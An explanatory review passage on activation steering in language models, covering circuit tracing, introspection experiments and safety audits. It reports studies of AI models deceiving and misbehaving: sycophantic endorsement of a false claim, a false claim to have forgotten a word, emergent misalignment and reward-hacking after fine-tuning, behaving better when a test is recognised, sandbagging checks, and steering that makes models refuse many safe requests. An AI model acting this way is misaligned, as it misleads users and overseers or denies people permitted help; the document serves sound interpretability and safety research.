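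In the Kobe Bryant example, ablation showed that the intermediate features affected the answer, so the argument that the example shows only that they were active understates the evidence. But ablation did not show that one feature led to the next, and researchers have to trace a circuit to show that.

### Steering along a traced circuit

A circuit is a set of features or neurons and the connections through which they produce an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layers using 30 million features, which lets researchers estimate how strongly each feature drives later ones. The resulting diagram describes this substitute for the model, so they checked it by steering the original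 model.

One prompt was about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before changing them to test the effects.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals |
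| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakened, but "Texas" barely changed |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model no longer completed the sentence with a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The last result is especially informative because the later steps applied the original question to the new state. If the California features only promoted words about California, the model might simply have named the state. The researchers had found these features by asking the same question about Oakland, so they had good reason to expect this answer before the swap.

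*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a similar circuit in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. An automatic search found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top prediction as expected, but steering the "state" group did not. Finding nearly the same steps in a different model, with a different unit of analysis, is encouraging, although choosing the neurons by hand could have introduced bias.

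A second experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested where a feature matters as well as what it does. The model had to continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. A vector that only promoted the word "green" should have worked at other positions too, particularly near the end of the line.

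They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The count may include near misses, since one of the printed successes ends in "hare". The intervention also changed how the model built the rest of the line, so that it led naturally to the new ending.

Some objections to steering also apply to circuit experiments. To change a request for an antonym into one for a synonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the features to six times their normal activation. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems. Their case studies show that these mechanisms exist, but don't establish that they explain most of the model's behaviour.

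### Steering and a model's reports about itself

Researchers can also use steering to study whether a model's reports about its internal state depend on that state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B answers when asked whether it detects an injected thought, which is a vector representing a concept such as bread.

The study identified 200 "gate" features that promote the answer "no". They tend to be most active without an injection, and an injection suppresses them. In runs with an injection, the researchers reset the gates to their values from runs without one. If the gates control the answer, this should bring back the "no".

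| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Reset the gates during an injection | Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Copy the gates' injected values into runs without an injection | Up to 25.1% of answers reported an injection |
| Reset the gates and ask only for the concept | Correct answers fell from 57.7% to 46.2% |

Together, the first two results are strong evidence that the gates help control whether the model reports an injection. The researchers used values that the features had taken in other runs, so they did not have to choose an arbitrary strength for the gates. The third result shows that the model names the concept largely through other routes. In a control experiment, changing 200 features that promote "yes" had no meaningful effect.

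In the same circuit, hundreds of thousands of earlier features each contribute weak evidence of an injection. Removing the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly, but removing all of them roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. A researcher who removed these features one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

Naming an injected concept is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the injection may promote the word directly. A model's report that an injection occurred is harder to explain this way, because a concept such as bread has no obvious connection with injected thoughts. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently an apple. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama gave none in 50, although zero out of 30 is compatible with a true false-alarm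 rate of almost 10%.

A model's denial that anything was injected can also be misleading. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their Qwen model's most likely answer was "no" with or without an injection, but its intermediate layers differed between the two cases. With suitable prompts, accuracy reached 84%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* warns that even when a model correctly reports and names an injection, the rest of its account may be invented.

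Steering can also test other self-reports. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes steering Llama 3.3 70B with features for deception and role-play, then asking whether it was conscious. The researchers also tested the steered model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, to see whether the features affected honesty more generally. Such an experiment can show what influences a claim of consciousness, but not whether the claim is true.

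### Ranking the evidence

For the claim that a model normally uses a feature in a particular way, the evidence ranks roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A label fits the strongest activations | "References to coffee" | Whether it fits other activations, and whether the feature affects behaviour |
| 2. Activity distinguishes the concept from close counterexamples | Bugs in code but not typos in prose | Whether the feature affects behaviour |
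| 3. Steering makes the model mention the concept | The Golden Gate Bridge | Whether the feature does more than promote certain words |
| 4. Steering changes a calculation or inference | Adding instead of multiplying | Whether the feature does this at its natural strength |
| 5. Ablation changes the expected answer but not a control answer | California matters for "Sacramento" but not for "Boston" | Whether this holds on other prompts, and how the features connect |
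| 6. Changing one step of a traced circuit has the predicted effect on later steps | Replacing Texas with California | Whether the circuit is typical, and whether the strength matters |
| 7. Predictions made in advance hold on random prompts and in another dictionary or model | The poems and the Llama neurons each meet part of this standard | How far the result extends to other behaviour |

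## Steering features that matter for safety

Developers want to know whether a language model flatters its users, makes false claims, helps with harmful requests or behaves better when it recognises a test. In experiments, steering has changed all these behaviours. So far, it has been more useful for studying a model before release than for controlling one already in use.

### Flattery, identity and a false claim

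In one test, a user told Claude 3 Sonnet that they had invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, the model replied that the saying was old and well known. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for sycophantic praise to 5 times its maximum activation, the model accepted the false claim and called the saying brilliant and the user an unmatched genius.

Another feature responds to dialogue and to the idea of an assistant. It was active on a wide range of prompts in the chat format, although the dictionary's training text contained no such chats. The model normally answered "Who are you?" by saying that it was an AI made by Anthropic. When the researchers clamped the feature to −2 times its maximum, it said that it was a person there to help. The researchers speculate that the feature is important to the model's assistant persona, although a negative clamp is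 only weak evidence of that.

The researchers also asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. A language model cannot do this on request, but the model claimed that it had. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they clamped it to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

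The conflict feature shows how a dictionary can help an auditor, since few people would have thought to search for it. Stories about dilemmas often include confessions, so the feature may simply make an admission more likely, and its effect doesn't establish that the model felt torn about lying. Steering either of two features produced the correction on a single prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the false claim.

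### Why a feature is not a motive

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such features. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things. A model trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots will probably have features for both, however it behaves.

The same caution applies when these features become active. The researchers asked the model questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and excluded features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts, entrapment and an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The model might use a feature for harmful AI to explain that its training made it harmless, or a feature for emotions to say that it has none, so these results do not imply that it has malicious goals.

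Steering can also force behaviour the model would not normally show. When researchers clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it. They compare this to forcing the model to do something its training had taught it to resist.

They thought it would be more informative to study when safety-related features become active. They also left open whether features could reveal that fine-tuning had made bad behaviour more likely, a question researchers at OpenAI investigated the following year.

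### Persona features and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset had 6,000 questions with answers. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

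To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers compared its features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
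4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm or fiction.

Steering towards the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The suppression is more convincing, because the researchers had selected the features for their ability to cause misalignment in the original model.

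Their explanation is that GPT-4o learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other behaviour. The written reasoning of o3-mini, another OpenAI model, provides some separate evidence for this. After training that rewarded bad answers, its reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy persona".

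An auditor could use the toxic persona feature as an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

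A rise in the toxic persona feature's activation is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove misbehaviour. Monitoring a single feature could also miss problems. For example, steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively easy audit because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, an automatic grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they don't know how well an auditor who didn't know which behaviour to measure could identify the harmful features by steering.

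Once a developer has found the problem, further training may fix it better than steering. In a model misaligned by training on insecure code, 35 steps of further training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead of secure code reduced them to 0.5%.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and lowered it to near normal in misaligned ones. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity.

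Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such stories may have taught the model these characters, but testing that would require training a model without them.

### The cost of more refusals

Refusal seems a natural target for steering because developers want models to turn down harmful requests. The main evidence comes from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The researchers started with the fewer than 100 features that were active while the model refused one dangerous request. They then looked for the one that most consistently increased refusals on a sample of 250 other questions.

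The table compares the effects of clamping this feature to 10 or 12 with those of a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates are from the Wild Guard benchmark, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
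| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At these rates, if 1% of 10,000 requests were unsafe, clamping to 10 would stop about 32 more unsafe requests and refuse about 3,400 more safe ones. An auditor who looked only at unsafe prompts would miss the extra refusals of safe requests and consider the steered model much safer. The real number of extra refusals would probably be lower, since Wild Guard includes harmless prompts that imitate attempts to get around safeguards, but safe requests greatly outnumber unsafe ones in ordinary use.

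Clamping the feature to 12 also reduced the average success rate of attacks spread over several messages, from 55.9% to 32.6%. The system prompt reduced it slightly further, to 29.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The lower benchmark scores are harder to explain. The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's answers to benchmark questions, and they had added the reconstruction error back, so neither refusals nor poor reconstruction explains the loss. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than any other.

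Steering with a feature for philosophy reduced accuracy even more in some tests. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Much of the loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from steering itself rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. This fits the social-bias study, in which strong steering with any of the 29 features reduced accuracy.

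The same pattern appeared in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and refusals of safe ones from 3.1% to 11.9%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

Steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe could avoid most of these losses, since the model would answer ordinary questions without steering. A larger dictionary might also have a narrower refusal feature with fewer side effects. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, although this requires access to the model's weights, which already makes other kinds of misuse possible.

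### Steering away from test awareness

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. During testing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Researchers can investigate this by using steering to suppress the awareness and checking whether the model then behaves worse.

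Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes such an experiment. The main test used 100 artificial scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved.

The researchers then steered away from 14 directions related to test awareness. Ten were dictionary features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were contrastive vectors. One was the difference between a prompt stating that the assistant was being tested and one stating that it was having a conversation.

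Every direction made the model mention testing less often. The most effective one raised the rate of misaligned actions from 0% to 8% or 9%, while most of the others raised it to between 1% and 5% or had no effect. Steering with ten random features of the same length produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 responses, so steering strength alone does not explain the increase. Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% of the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

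The model's perfect score therefore seems to have depended partly on test awareness, but the effect of steering varied between tests. Steering raised the rate of misaligned actions to only a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, and the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

The increase has other possible explanations. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether this was right, which it usually does discuss when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have damaged its reasoning. Another possibility is that the directions represent ethical behaviour as well as test awareness, so suppressing them would weaken both. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the features nor the contrasting prompts refer to good or bad behaviour.

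Even if test awareness does improve the model's behaviour, the model is not necessarily planning to deceive the testers. Recognising a test might just remind it of its principles.

Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention testing, four of the features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance. These features probably play some role in the model's normal behaviour, but they explain little of the variation between responses.

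### Follow-up tests on newer Claude models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5 later in 2025, Anthropic removed some kinds of training data and tasks that it suspected of increasing test awareness. It then repeated the steering experiment with somewhat different directions and tests. Steering increased misaligned behaviour only slightly, and only in some tests. In simulated conversations, steering with random features had similar but weaker effects, so part of the increase came from steering in general.

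Anthropic concluded that test awareness influenced Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's. By the end of training, however, mentions of being tested were about as common in Opus 4.5's outputs as in Sonnet 4.5's. The frequency of these mentions may therefore be a poor guide to how much test awareness affects a model's behaviour.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used contrastive vectors instead of dictionary features. Steering away from the "testing" direction and towards "conversation" moderately increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. The model may therefore be more likely to help with misuse in ordinary use than in tests. Alternatively, it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it could also do in ordinary use. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

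Steering also reduced mentions of testing more than it reduced the model's awareness of being tested. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the steered model almost stopped mentioning tests. Anthropic then applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, to 50 random tokens from each response. The oracle's descriptions still showed signs of test awareness in a fairly high share of responses.

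This measure may overstate how much test awareness remained, because a response counted if even one of the 50 tokens showed a sign of it. If the tool wrongly reported test awareness on 2% of tokens, independently of each other, about 64% of responses would count by mistake. But if much of the awareness remained, the experiment may underestimate how much test awareness affects the model's behaviour.

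The same problem affects tests for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Steering away from test awareness or refusal did not significantly change either Opus model's scores on questions about practical biology. This is some evidence against sandbagging, but only to the extent that steering suppressed test awareness. In the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still found significant test awareness that the model did not always put into words.

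### Removed features and use in products

A company that offers feature steering to the public has to decide which features to include. Goodfire removed 30% of the features from one of its two Llama dictionaries and 3.5% from the other, but these figures include dead features, so the number of harmful features is unknown. Most of the harms that concerned the company involved graphic descriptions of criminal content, which came from the chats used to train the autoencoders.

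Removing a feature from a dictionary stops users from selecting it but does not change the language model. It also makes the dictionary less useful for auditing, because auditors would especially want to monitor features for harmful content. Goodfire therefore let safety researchers request the full dictionaries. It did not think that publishing dictionaries for the leading open models of the time would meaningfully increase risks such as biological weapons or mass persuasion.

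Public access to steering has been limited and sometimes brief. Golden Gate Claude was online for only a day. Goodfire's service lasted longer and let developers build steering into their own software, but the company announced the service's deprecation in February 2026 without giving a reason.

The experiments on refusal suggest why constant steering is hard to use in a product. It makes answers less accurate for every user, even when the steered behaviour is irrelevant to their question, and a prompt often achieves the same aim with less damage. The loss of accuracy matters less in an audit because the answers are discarded after the test. Anthropic recommends making audits of a model's internal activity a standard part of safety testing before release.
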